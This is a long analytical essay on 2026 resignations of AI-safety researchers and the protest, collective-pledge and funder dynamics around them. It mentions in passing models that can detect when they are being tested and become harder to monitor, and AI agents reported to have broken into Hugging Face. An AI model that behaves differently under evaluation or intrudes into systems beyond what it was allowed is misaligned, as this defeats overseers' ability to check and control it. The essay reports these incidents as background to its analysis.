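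The researcher whose resignation Nolan (2026) covers in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic that "neither company is acting responsibly." According to Nolan's summary, he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped what was at stake for civilisation. He thought Anthropic's staff had, but that they felt they had to reach superintelligence first because they believed no competitor would be as responsible. He also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that senior researchers who sounded measured in the press were frightened in private.

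He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that pressure to race would make Anthropic cut corners, though he had not seen it compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His breaking point was that pressure combined with models that were becoming harder to monitor, including some that can detect when someone is testing them. His reasoning is close to the directors' model because what he expected to happen mattered more than what the company had done.

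Coxon cited the Anthropic shares he had given up as proof that he had nothing to gain from talking up the company. He still has a stake in OpenAI, which is more awkward. At Stanford University on 9 November, he called it "blood money" and explained that he liked money, according to an Agence France-Presse interview in The Standard (2026). After widespread mockery, he promised to give its full value to AI safety organisations, which he did not name. The slowdown he wants would probably make the shares worth less, so owning them gives him no obvious motive to exaggerate.

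Two senior colleagues publicly agreed with Coxon and kept their jobs. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct, that he personally put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%, and that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that concern rises with seniority. The Indian Express's *‘We need more time’* (2026) soon misattributed Hubinger's estimate to Coxon, and Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI safety leader quits, warning AI companys culture is broken* misattributed it to Anthropic.

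Anthropic and OpenAI did not immediately respond to requests for comment, the Associated Press reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive called for slower development four days after the post, but nobody has shown that the post was the reason.

The post had over 115 million views by the next day, Axios reported. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert gives a plausible explanation for its spread in his newsletter, Interconnects. Researchers had been giving such warnings for years with little effect, he writes, but by September the public had read about OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face and about AI solving famous mathematical problems. Coxon had also arranged an exclusive story with The Wall Street Journal. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked advocacy groups beforehand to spread the post, though he offers no proof and thinks nobody foresaw how far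 it would go. Lambert had no reason to flatter Coxon, since he considers human extinction too unlikely to be worth discussing, but he accepts that a substantial group of employees at the leading developers hold views similar to Coxon's.

### Who left before and after him

If one resignation can prompt others, this one should have, because far more people saw it than any earlier exit and senior colleagues vouched for its message. These are the other departures over AI risk, from the summer of 2026 to early December, that the press connected with it.

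| Person | Employer and work | Left | Spoke publicly | Connection with other exits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilal Chughtai | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | July | 14 September | Left before Coxon |
| Josh Engels | Google DeepMind, AGI safety | About 22 August | 12 September | Left before Coxon |
| Joe Benton | Anthropic, safety research | About 28 August | 11 September | Left before Coxon, whose exit led him to write sooner |
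| Robert O'Callahan | Google, tools for designing AI chips | Late September | 25 September | Denies any connection |
| David Robinson | OpenAI, safety reports | By 3 October | 3 October | Agrees with "other recently departed staff" |

There is no documented wave of resignations after Coxon's. Of these five people, one left Google and one left OpenAI after him, but none left Anthropic. Neither man gave Coxon's exit, or anyone else's, as his reason for leaving.

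The departures looked like a wave largely because of the order in which they were announced. DNA India's *‘AI can kill us all’* (2026) reported that Chughtai and Engels had resigned within days of Coxon's warning, but in the post it reproduced, Engels says he had left three weeks earlier. Mediafax's *IA „ne-ar putea ucide pe toți* (2026), citing Le Figaro, reported that Chughtai had worked at Google DeepMind only until July.

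O'Callahan called the overlap with the other resignations a coincidence, saying he had chosen the date well in advance because he was about to go backpacking with friends, according to Financial Express' *'Want future work to be pro-human'*. His denial should carry some weight, because he had no need to raise the question. His team was making AI cheaper and faster, which he thought was bad for people, and he saw practically no chance of moving to a Google project that did not speed AI up. 凤凰网's *谷歌员工因担忧超级智能辞职* (2026), relaying Business Insider, adds that he thought ignoring the effects of his work was incompatible with his Christian faith.

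Robinson's case is less clear. He had helped draft OpenAI's framework for judging dangerous capabilities and overseen the safety reports for 12 model launches. His essay in The Atlantic argued that releasing systems and then fixing what goes wrong guarantees failures, and that these grow as the systems do. OpenAI replied that it holds models back when it needs to slow down. The company had disbanded its Preparedness team in August and divided the work among other teams, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards*. That decision affected Robinson's own field, so it is more likely to have influenced him than a stranger's resignation from a competitor. The essay appeared two days after OpenAI reportedly fired Korbak, Balesni and Wang, but Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) notes that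 TechCrunch reported no connection between the two.

The tightest cluster was Engels, Benton and Coxon, who left within about two and a half weeks, from two companies, before most of the public had heard of Coxon. The July break-in at Hugging Face is an obvious candidate for a common cause, since Benton and Coxon both cited such incidents and Engels pointed to models hacking organisations. It explains Chughtai's departure less well, because he left that month and may have decided to leave before the break-in.

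Engels and Benton also both went to METR, which had investigated the break-in. They could have agreed to leave together, but METR could instead have recruited each of them separately, and neither has described any agreement.

The lack of a wave is still only moderate evidence against runs. Such a table omits people who resign quietly, and the large developers must have lost many employees that autumn. The lock-up also gave Anthropic's staff a reason to wait, so someone Coxon persuaded in September could reasonably still have been working there in December.

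Publicity alone does not seem to produce exits. El Observador's list of people who left with public warnings includes eight from OpenAI in 2024, whose posts each reached a small fraction of Coxon's audience. All eight had lived through the same boardroom crisis. Most readers of Coxon's post had never worked with him, and his colleagues at Anthropic had known him for only four months. Exits may spread through friendship and shared work, in which case a newcomer's famous resignation is a weak test of whether one departure makes the next more likely.

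### Speaking up and staying

In the week after Coxon's post, Hubinger and Marks spoke while still employed, and Benton, Engels and Chughtai explained exits that had already happened. Benton (2026) writes in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that he had planned to write about his decision at some point, but Coxon's resignation made him want to say more right away. This is the clearest statement by anyone in this group that one person's exit affected what another did, in this case when he spoke about leaving.

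Coxon had similarly urged researchers at other companies to "call for different conditions", according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race*. People can make that demand without resigning.

The economist Albert Hirschman called leaving an organisation "exit" and speaking up "voice". In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) he worried that when leaving is easy, an organisation loses the members most likely to complain. He later found that exit and voice had strengthened each other in East Germany in 1989. Thousands of people fled through Hungary, which helped to bring others onto the streets, and some demonstrators chanted that they were staying. In Timur Kuran's model of hidden doubts, people can also speak up without anyone leaving.

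Hubinger and Marks are imperfect examples of people revealing hidden doubts. Both are senior, and their employer has always said that AI could be dangerous, so they risked little by speaking. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had already signed a letter in July asking for ways to slow development. Coxon's exit may have brought a much larger audience to people who were already willing to talk, without changing what junior employees dared to say. People who speak now could also leave later if speaking achieves nothing.

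A colleague's exit can also make those who remain more satisfied and more committed, as David Krackhardt and Lyman Porter found in *When Friends Leave* (1985) among fast-food employees who had been close to leavers. Perhaps these employees had to explain to themselves why they stayed. Researchers who believe that someone less careful would replace them already have a reason, and Benton reports that many of the people he knows in safety research believe this.

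### Records that would settle the matter

AI developers already hold most of the necessary records. The essential ones are the date each person gave notice, their team and manager at the time, their vesting dates, and whether the company ended the job. Newspapers are a poor substitute because they can disagree even on dates. Nolan puts Coxon's announcement on a Monday, while the Associated Press puts it on a Tuesday. Anthropic's listing will not help much, because the public filings cover directors and senior officers, not researchers.

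With those records, a researcher could find every employee who left for reasons unconnected with the company, such as illness, a refused visa or a family move, and compare the teammates left behind with similar staff who had lost nobody. If *p* and *q* are the two groups' chances of resigning in the next three months, an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level requires about

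*n* = 7.84 × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

people in each group. Annual turnover of 15% means about 4% a quarter. If losing a teammate doubled that to 8%, the study would need about 550 people in each group, or 61 such departures from teams of ten. If it raised the chance only to 6%, the study would need just over 200 departures. Teammates' decisions are linked, so the true requirement is higher still.

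No single developer has enough safety staff to produce these numbers in a reasonable time. Several companies would have to pool several years of records on all their technical employees, and the result would describe engineers in general better than it would describe people who fear that AI will kill everyone. It would also leave out the effect of a protest, for the same reason that the German deaths do.

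Measuring that effect would require asking the staff. A regular anonymous survey could record whether they were thinking of leaving and whether they had raised a concern with a manager, before and after a colleague's public resignation. An independent body running the survey at several developers could compare the leaver's team with teams that had read the resignation post but had never met its author. The survey would also include people who raised concerns and stayed, who don't appear in resignation records.

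## Whether staff can commit in advance to act together

Worried employees could agree to sign a letter or resign only if enough colleagues make the same promise. This conditional commitment could protect them from acting alone. An anonymous survey could show them how many colleagues agree with them, but it would not protect the first person to act if nobody followed.

In *Conditional Disclosure as a Coordination Device*, Cashman (2026) works out when a promise to act if enough others do will recruit people who would not sign an open letter. He applies it to speaking out. People sign a statement and agree to its publication under their names, and an administrator keeps the signatures secret until enough people have signed.

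### Nineteen signatures and twenty

Suppose 50 people work on safety at a developer, and some of them want to publish a letter objecting to a release. They agree on the exact wording, a deadline and a threshold of 20 signatures.

If only 19 of the required 20 people have signed by the deadline, the administrator publishes nothing and destroys the list, so managers never learn who was willing to sign. If one more person signs, the administrator publishes all 20 names at once, so nobody is exposed alone or in a small group. On an open letter, the first signer is exposed alone until someone else signs, and if the campaign stalls at 19, managers know who all 19 are.

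Organisers can hide who signed more easily than they can hide that a campaign exists. If they publish a running count of signatures and it stops at 19, no signer is exposed, but managers learn that 31 of the 50 did not sign, which may encourage them. Cashman's strictest version therefore keeps the campaign secret too, which means recruiting people quietly.

Somebody has to check that each signer is one of the 50, keep the list secret, count honestly and publish it on time. A law firm, a regulator or a union could do all of this, but signers would have to trust one organisation that could leak, alter or suppress the list. Cashman also describes a way to divide the work. One body certifies who may sign before any campaign begins, another collects encrypted signatures that it cannot read, and several trustees each hold part of the key. If any three of five trustees can open the list together,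 it would take three dishonest trustees to expose the 19. After a failed attempt, the trustees erase their parts of the key. Other researchers have built prototypes of similar systems, but Cashman says his full design still needs to be built and audited.

### Why a short list exposes its signers

Cashman argues that a company can punish a few signers more easily than many, because retaliation takes up managers' time and attention. A large group can also document retaliation and publicise it together. Safety researchers have some extra protection, because they are hard to replace and a company with 50 of them would lose 40% of the team by firing 20.

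An invented example shows how much the secrecy helps. Suppose 30 of the 50 share the concern, and five of them will sign whatever happens. Each of *n* named signers loses 120 − 4*n*, which is 100 on a list of five, 40 on a list of 20 and nothing on a list of 30. Each of the other 25 gains *e* from publicly supporting the statement.

As in the global games described earlier, the marginal person thinks every final number between five and 30 is equally likely. The average cost over that range is 50, so she signs an open letter only if *e* is above 50.

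With a sealed letter and a threshold of 20, she sees a 40% chance of publication, and the average cost if it happens is 20. Suppose signing also takes trouble worth 4, whether or not the letter appears. She breaks even when

0.4(*e* − 20) − 4 = 0,

which gives *e* = 30. But a list that only just reaches 20 costs each signer 40, and Cashman's result covers only people who would be willing to appear on the shortest list that the administrator might publish. The sealed letter therefore requires an *e* of at least 40. Someone whose *e* is 45 would sign it but would not sign the open letter.

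| Letter | Cost of appearing on the shortest published list | Estimated chance of publication | Value of *e* needed to sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 100 | Certain | 50 |
| Sealed, threshold 20 | 40 | 40% | 40 |
| Sealed, threshold 25 | 20 | 20% | 30 |
| Sealed, threshold 28 | 8 | 8% | 54 |

A higher threshold protects signers better but is harder to reach. At a threshold of 28, people's effort would be wasted so often that more of them choose the open letter.

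Cashman uses "the vanguard" for the people who would sign regardless. In some circumstances, this group has to be large enough to reach the threshold alone, perhaps because the danger is so plain that 20 people would sign unprompted. Otherwise, undecided people would have no firm reason to sign. The earlier walkout model similarly needed cases so bad that some people would resign alone.

People who have already spoken out are well placed to sign first. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon while working at Anthropic, so they would reveal little by signing, and their names might protect junior colleagues.

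Cashman describes several situations in which the contract does not help. Acting as a group gives no protection if the company can punish 20 people as easily as one, and it makes things worse if the company reacts more harshly to a large group. If the vanguard is already large enough to reach the threshold, secrecy only adds work. If someone leaks the lists that failed to reach the threshold, the signers are as exposed as they would be on an open letter, and they have done more work.

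Cashman's argument also requires each signature to make the next more attractive, which free riding can prevent. He assumes that signers benefit privately from being named and, in his small-group version, that non-signers gain nothing when a letter appears. Those assumptions are reasonable for people who mainly want to be honest in public, but less so for people who mainly want the company to change course, because they might prefer to let 20 others sign. The paper is purely theoretical, so nobody yet knows how large the effect would be among real employees.

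### From signing to leaving

When the administrator publishes the names, the signers have done everything they promised. A pledge to resign is harder to enforce, because after the twentieth person signs, all 20 still have to give notice, and any of them can change their mind. A lawyer could hold signed resignation letters and deliver them together, but a company that wanted to keep its staff would probably let people withdraw them the next morning.

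*Owning What Can Quit* (Cumming, 2026) studies editorial boards that left academic journals as a group. A commercial publisher usually owns the journal's title, but the journal's reputation depends on scholars who typically are not the publisher's employees. If the scholars fall out with the publisher, they can resign and start a competing journal.

In Cumming's model, a member who leaves pays a personal cost of moving and gains *v* only if enough colleagues leave to make the successor viable. Staying costs *c*, because the member has to accept the owner's policy. A member therefore leaves if the cost of moving is less than *v* + *c* when they expect the successor to be viable, or less than *c* when they expect it to fail.

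Suppose the 50 safety staff have moving costs of 2, 4, 6 and so on up to 100, with *v* = 60 and *c* = 10, and a successor organisation needs at least 20 of them to succeed. If they all expect it to succeed, the 34 people with costs below 70 leave, which is enough for it to succeed. If they all expect it to fail, only the four with costs below 10 leave, and it fails. Without a guarantee, either outcome is possible.

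If a scholarly society or another host promises in advance to support the successor however few people leave, each of the 34 is better off leaving whatever the others do, so only the first outcome remains. The promise has to be unconditional. If an investor offered to pay only if 20 people came, each person would still have to guess what the others would do, and both outcomes would remain possible.

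Cumming therefore predicts that nearly everyone will leave where an organisation has committed itself to a successor, and that departures will otherwise be scattered. He illustrates this with two journals owned by the publisher Elsevier. At *Games and Economic Behavior*, the remaining editors and 58 of the 62 advisory editors resigned in 2026 after Elsevier declined to renew the chief editor's contract. At *Finance Research Letters*, several board members resigned individually in 2014, and no successor followed.

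The first example fits the theory less well than it seems to, because the Game Theory Society may not have given the editors any guarantee before they resigned. The society did not say until October 2026, after the resignations, that it was exploring a successor.

Cumming's wider data don't test the prediction directly either, because he recorded whether a successor journal followed each mass resignation but not what share of the board left. He coded all 57 mass resignations from 2015 to 2026 on a list kept by Retraction Watch, a site that reports on problems in scientific publishing. Successors followed or were planned in six of the seven cases where a society was affiliated with a publisher-owned journal, compared with 17 of the 38 where no society was involved. If planned journals don't count, the first figure falls to four of seven, and the difference could easily be chance. In more than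 half of the 57 cases, editors resigned together with no known successor, which the simple model does not predict.

Cumming discloses that he was one of the editors Elsevier appointed to *Finance Research Letters* and that he has since had a dispute with the company.

Academic editors can usually resign and keep their university salaries, but an AI researcher who resigns gives up a salary and unvested shares. A new AI developer also needs far more money than a new journal, and a funder cannot guarantee everything that would make it worth joining. For example, a researcher who wants to keep working with her colleagues gains little from a well-funded developer if only three of them join.

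A public pledge to resign can work even if nobody leaves. Suppose a group would carry out its threat only if its loss from starting again were below 50, and that it would lose 10 in credibility by backing down after a public pledge. After pledging, it will leave if its loss from starting again is below 60. A company that would lose more from the exit than it gains from the disputed decision should then give way.

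Cumming argues that such pressure has to come before the resignations. In the 19 cases involving an editor's replacement, the owner never reversed the decision after the board had resigned. A list of resignations omits boards whose threats succeeded, and he found one documented case of a successful threat, at the *European Law Journal* in 2018. He also counts the OpenAI revolt of 2023 as a success, when Microsoft's job offer made the threat credible. He writes that the decision was reversed before anyone left, but Greg Brockman had already quit.

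### The group that founded Anthropic

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together, with plans for a new project. On 29 December 2020, OpenAI announced that Dario Amodei, its vice-president of research, was leaving after nearly five years and planning the project with a handful of colleagues. His sister Daniela Amodei, vice-president of safety and policy, also left, as did Jack Clark, the policy director, and the researchers Tom Brown, Sam McCandlish, Benjamin Mann and Chris Olah. Jared Kaplan, a physicist who had worked with OpenAI, joined them. Counts of the group range from seven to about 15, depending on whether they include colleagues who followed in the next few months.

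In May 2021, Anthropic announced that it had raised $124 million in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had long supported work on AI risk. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also invested.

Dario Amodei told Fortune in 2023 that the group that left OpenAI had believed models would keep improving with more computing power and also needed work on safety. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was unproductive to argue with someone else's vision, and better to leave with people one trusts and pursue one's own. He denied that they had left over OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. Mann has said that safety was not OpenAI's top priority. They gave these accounts years later, while running a competitor that markets itself partly on safety, so they had an interest in remembering their departure as principled.

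OpenAI's announcement shows that the group was already planning a project together, so their departure looks like an agreed joint exit rather than a run. It fits Cumming's prediction only partly, because the group had a successor but most of OpenAI's staff stayed. Paul Christiano, who led work there on aligning language models, left in early 2021 to start a separate non-profit.

It is unclear when the investors first promised the money. If they promised it before the group resigned, regardless of how many people left, they provided the guarantee that Cumming describes. If they promised it afterwards, the group took a risk and succeeded, which his model also allows. A dozen people who know and trust one another can also coordinate by talking, without a sealed list or a formal guarantee.

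A group leaving today to build a leading developer would need far more than the $124 million Anthropic first raised, which was about a thousandth of what OpenAI raised in its early 2026 round. A group that wanted only to do safety research or evaluate other companies' models could start with much less.

### What AI staff have signed

AI staff signed two large public letters in 2026. The first, "We Will Not Be Divided", came out of a dispute in February, when Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that kill without human oversight. The letter asked the leaders of Google and OpenAI to "stand together" and refuse the same demands, according to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*.

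The organisers of the open letter supporting Anthropic were trying to solve a problem like the one Cashman studies. *Open letter from employees of Google and OpenAI in support of Anthropic* (Reece, 2026) quotes them as writing that the government was trying to divide the companies by making each fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand". But because the letter was open, early signers had to either appear on a short list or withhold their names.

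The letter had more than 200 signatures on 27 February, according to Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026). Engadget later counted over 450, almost 400 of them from Google, and Fortune (2026) counted nearly 900 by 10 March. As with the growing count at OpenAI in 2023, each signature may have made it safer for the next person to sign, or people may simply have taken a few days to hear about the letter.

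Several hundred people signed, but far fewer are known to have left. Fortune reported that OpenAI had lost "at least one staffer" over the controversy, and named Caitlin Kalinowski, who had led hardware and robotics there. Others may have resigned quietly, but the gap shows that signing is much easier than leaving.

The second letter, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on 28 July. It asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI development, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. It did not ask any company to slow down by itself. Its central point, according to The Decoder, is that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone. The developers are therefore in a similar position to their staff, since some might slow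 down if they were sure the others would too.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the public list on launch day. It had 1,134 signers, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. A day later the total was above 1,200, Fortune (2026) reported.

Most of the signers took little risk. About three quarters worked at Anthropic or OpenAI, and both companies had endorsed the letter. Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist had signed it, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In Cashman's terms, the vanguard was already large enough to protect everyone else at the two companies, so a sealed list would only have added trouble.

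Even so, 267 of the 1,134, or 24%, withheld their names. Some may have worked for companies that had not endorsed the letter, and others may have wanted to avoid attention. Six of the 13 signers of the 2024 letter on the right to warn about AI were anonymous, according to The Hill. This fits the idea that short lists are more dangerous to sign, but the 2024 letter also criticised the signers' own employers, which would make people cautious on a list of any length.

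In both 2026 letters, the signers asked other people to act but did not commit to any action of their own if those people refused. The clearest example of AI staff threatening to leave together is still OpenAI's letter of November 2023, though even that was not quite a promise. The signers wrote that they "may choose to resign" and join Microsoft, but added that they would do so imminently unless the board stepped down. They also had no arrangement to keep their names secret until enough people had signed.

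### What could go wrong with a sealed pledge

A company, or an employee loyal to it, could sign in bad faith to push the list over the threshold and then publicly recant. The remaining signers would be on a shorter list than they had agreed to. Cashman proposes raising the threshold by the largest number who might do this. If 20 steadfast signers are enough for safety and at most three people might recant, the administrator should wait for 23. If the five committed signers are reliable but a quarter of the others might recant, the threshold should be 5 + 15/0.75 = 25. Organisers would find it hard to know how many colleagues might recant.

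Leaks are more dangerous because a fake campaign could exist only to collect names. In the earlier example, take the person whose *e* is 45 and suppose that a dishonest administrator would pass her name to the company, leaving her as exposed as if she were on a list of five. By Cashman's formula, she should sign only if she is at least

104 / (104 + 6) ≈ 95%

sure that the campaign is genuine. The 104 is the harm from a leak plus the trouble of signing, and the 6 is what she expects to gain from an honest campaign. A person with so little to gain needs to trust the administrator almost completely.

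Organisers also have to reach colleagues without alerting managers, and companies can make that difficult. Google staff protested in 2018 over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. A person quoted by Fortune (2026) said that Google then closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, and that organising there was now harder. Staff can use private phones instead, but OpenAI counted disappearing messages against the researchers it fired in October 2026. A company's security team might regard a secret list of encrypted signatures in the same way.

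Publishing once 20 people have signed would not rule out retaliation. Cashman assumes that any 20 people protect one another equally well, but a company can choose whom to punish. It could dismiss the three most junior signers and keep the famous ones, or wait six months and reorganise the team. Colleagues who stood together on the day of publication might by then be less willing to fight again.

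Promises can also become outdated. If someone signs in January and the list reaches 20 names in June, the company may have delayed the product by then, or the signer may have changed her mind. A short deadline and a right to withdraw would help, though every withdrawal makes the total less dependable. Pledges to resign become outdated faster, because the list might fill up a week before a signer's vesting date.

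Staff who sign a pledge to act together still owe legal duties to their employer. They are not allowed to reveal confidential information, however many of them sign. Whistleblower laws protect certain reports of danger, but not pledges between colleagues. American labour law protects many employees who act together over their working conditions, but it generally excludes supervisors, and it may not cover warnings about danger to the public.

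Senior staff who recruit colleagues to join a competitor while still employed can also breach their duty of loyalty. In England, the brokerage Tullett Prebon won a case in 2010 against BGC, a competitor that had tried to recruit large numbers of Tullett Prebon's brokers. Staff who agreed only to resign, without a new employer lined up, would probably face less legal risk. But they would also lack the host that, in Cumming's model, makes a joint exit likely to succeed.

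## Whether a few informed funders behave differently from a large market

A developer's main funders can telephone each other, whereas staff who want to act together have to find one another without alerting their managers. The funders are few, they employ analysts, and they can question the company's managers before they pay. Theory partly supports the view that they would judge an AI developer better than a crowd of shareholders would, and panic less often, but it also gives reasons why a small group could do worse.

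### Copying the investors ahead

The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained how a crowd can go wrong in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In their model, people choose one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not why.

Suppose investors decide in turn whether to back a company that is equally likely to be sound or unsound. Each has done private research, which gives the right answer two times in three. The first investor follows her research. The second follows his if it agrees with her choice, and otherwise tosses a coin, because the evidence on each side is equal. If both invest, the third should invest too, even if her own research is discouraging. Her research cancels out the first investor's, and the second investor's choice still counts slightly in the company's favour.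 Everyone after her is in the same position, so they all invest whatever their own research shows.

If the first two make different choices, these cancel out and the third investor starts afresh. Each pair therefore starts a cascade on the right choice with probability 5/9, on the wrong choice with probability 2/9, and on neither with probability 2/9. A pair that starts none leaves the next pair where it began, so the probability that the crowd ends up wrong is

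(2/9) / (5/9 + 2/9) = 2/7 ≈ 29%.

An investor who ignored everyone else would be wrong 33% of the time, and thousands of investors deciding one after another in a queue do hardly better. If nine investors instead pool their research and follow the majority, they are wrong only when at least five of them were misled, which happens about 14.5% of the time. Three investors who pool their research are wrong 26% of the time, which is still better than an endless queue.

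This seems to favour the small group, but the model assumes a fixed price. That is roughly true of a private funding round, where later investors usually accept the valuation the first ones negotiated. It is also true of a stock market listing until trading begins, and Welch applied the same reasoning to listings in *Sequential Sales, Learning, and Cascades* (1992). Once shares trade freely, each purchase raises the price, and Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky showed in 1998 that this stops the simple kind of cascade.

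For example, suppose a share will be worth $1 if the company is sound and nothing if it is not. At a fixed price of 50 cents, a third investor who sees two others buy will also buy, even if her own research is discouraging, because she still values the share at about 56 cents. In a market, the two purchases would have pushed the price to 80 cents. She would value the share at 67 cents and sell, and the price would then reflect her research. Avery and Zemsky found that copying can return when traders are also unsure how well informed the others are. Still, investors seem more likely to copy one another when a company approaches them one by one at a fixed valuation than when they trade a listed share.

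### When funders share a source

Pooling helps only if the nine investors did their research separately. If they all rely on the same briefing from the company's managers, they are wrong as often as a single investor, which is slightly more often than the queue. If *q* is the chance that they share one source, their error rate is *q*/3 + 0.145(1 − *q*), which is lower than the queue's as long as *q* is below about 75%.

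Investors in private AI companies depend heavily on managers for financial information. In October 2026, OpenAI told prospective investors that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a source cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). OpenAI doesn't publish regular accounts that outsiders could use to check such figures.

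A listed company has to publish audited accounts, and American rules forbid it to give important news to favoured investors first. Neither requirement reveals much about safety. Private funders and stock market investors both have to learn about safety mainly from managers, who want their money, or from staff, who have promised confidentiality.

### One large investor

A small group also differs from a market because one member can be large enough to decide the outcome. Giancarlo Corsetti and three colleagues studied this in *Does One Soros Make a Difference?* (2004), named after the investor George Soros, who bet heavily against the pound in 1992. Their model is a global game in which one large trader and many small ones decide whether to attack a currency. The large trader's presence makes the small traders more willing to attack, though the effect can be slight if the large trader is poorly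 informed. The large trader has much more influence if the small traders can see what it does before they choose.

The walkout formula from earlier shows part of the reason. Suppose an investor who joins a funding round bears a cost *c* and gains *b* only if the round reaches a share *k* of its target. With many small investors, *b* must exceed *c*/(1 − *k*), which is 25 when *c* is 10 and *k* is 0.6. Now let one investor control a share λ of the target and decide first, in public. If it invests, the small investors need *b* to exceed

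*c*(1 − λ) / (1 − *k*),

and if it refuses, they need *b* to exceed

*c*(1 − λ) / (1 − λ − *k*).

With λ at 30%, these figures are 17.5 and 70. The large investor's choice changes the benefit others require by a factor of four, even if they learn nothing about the company from it. In practice, they would also assume that the large investor knew something about the company.

OpenAI's March 2026 round was more concentrated than this. Amazon supplied $50 billion, or 41% of the money, while individual investors supplied about $3 billion, or 2.5%, according to Verdict's *OpenAI closes $122bn funding round at $852bn valuation* (2026). If OpenAI had needed at least 80% of the money, a refusal by Amazon, Nvidia or SoftBank alone would have made the round fail, but refusals by all the other investors combined would not have. Because each large funder supplies so much of the money, it can either start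 a run or prevent one. OpenAI's investors were also few enough to press for Sam Altman's return within a weekend in November 2023.

### What a resignation tells an investor

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 10% chance that a developer is hiding a serious safety problem. Suppose also that someone resigns in public protest in 60% of years at a company with such a problem, and still does in 30% of years at a company without one, because some researchers fear AI no matter who builds it. A protest resignation then raises the investor's estimate to about 18%.

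An investor learns much more when a leaver names a specific failure that outsiders can check. If this happens in 20% of years at a company with a hidden problem and in 1% at a company without one, seeing it raises the investor's estimate of the chance of a hidden problem to about 69%. Confidentiality removes most of this extra information, because a researcher who saw a specific failure may have to publish much the same letter as one who is simply afraid of the technology. Private investors can ask managers why somebody left, but managers have a strong incentive to play down the reason.

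Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was a weak signal in this sense, because he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. His fears applied to every leading developer, so they gave investors little reason to prefer another one. He raised them while the company was preparing for a stock market listing. The State of AI argues that these preparations changed what Anthropic's own warnings meant. Talking about existential risk had helped the company's brand for years, but it can be liable for such warnings in a prospectus (the document that describes a company to prospective shareholders).

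Investors might also fully believe the warnings and still keep their shares. Zvi Mowshowitz jokes in his newsletter, thezvi, that if AI kills everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds will perform identically. Selling shares protects nobody from that outcome, so the share price can hardly reflect it. Investors have more reason to worry about smaller disasters. In the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), Trevor Noren of Sage Road Research says the more immediate question is what misbehaving models mean for a company's ability to grow.

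Nothing suggests that Coxon's exit drove investors away. The Paypers reports that, about a month later, prospective buyers thought Anthropic might be worth up to $2 trillion, about twice its valuation in its last private round. They might have offered more if he had stayed, but an effect large enough to endanger the listing would have been visible.

Investors do react to departures that affect profits more directly. *Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) reports that Jensen Huang's resignation as chief executive of Nvidia in November 2026 caused concern across the AI sector. Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November, and AI-related shares then led a broad rally, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic falls below US$83 IPO price in swift reversal after record listing*.

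### How funders have withdrawn

The clearest case of a funder withdrawing money from a leading AI developer is Elon Musk's break with OpenAI, which was then a charity that relied on donations. Musk was a co-founder and a major donor. In a 2024 account of the dispute, OpenAI wrote that he and the other leaders had agreed in late 2017 to create a for-profit company, and that he wanted a majority of the shares, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. He withheld funding during the talks, and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, covered salaries and running costs. Musk left the board in February 2018, which OpenAI said at the time would avoid a conflict with Tesla's work on AI.

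OpenAI lost cash it had been counting on when Musk withdrew his funding. Musk had long warned about the dangers of AI, but by OpenAI's account they quarrelled over control and whether OpenAI could keep up with Google. OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, so it had reason to present his motives unfavourably. The withdrawal did not start a run, because another donor replaced the money.

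The cryptocurrency exchange FTX and its sister trading firm invested about $500 million in Anthropic in 2022 and went bankrupt that November. In 2024 the administrators sold the stake, nearly 8% of the company, for about $1.3 billion to repay creditors. Anthropic lost no cash, because the buyers paid the bankrupt estate. The sale also didn't signal lost confidence in Anthropic, since the administrators needed the money whatever they thought of the company.

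In March 2025 SoftBank agreed to lead an investment of up to $40 billion in OpenAI, but it could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI did not restructure its for-profit business by the end of that year. OpenAI finished restructuring in October, and SoftBank had paid in full by the end of December, so OpenAI again lost nothing. Investors in the $6.6 billion round of October 2024 had an even stronger right to take their money back if OpenAI did not convert within two years, according to insider.gr's *OpenAI*.

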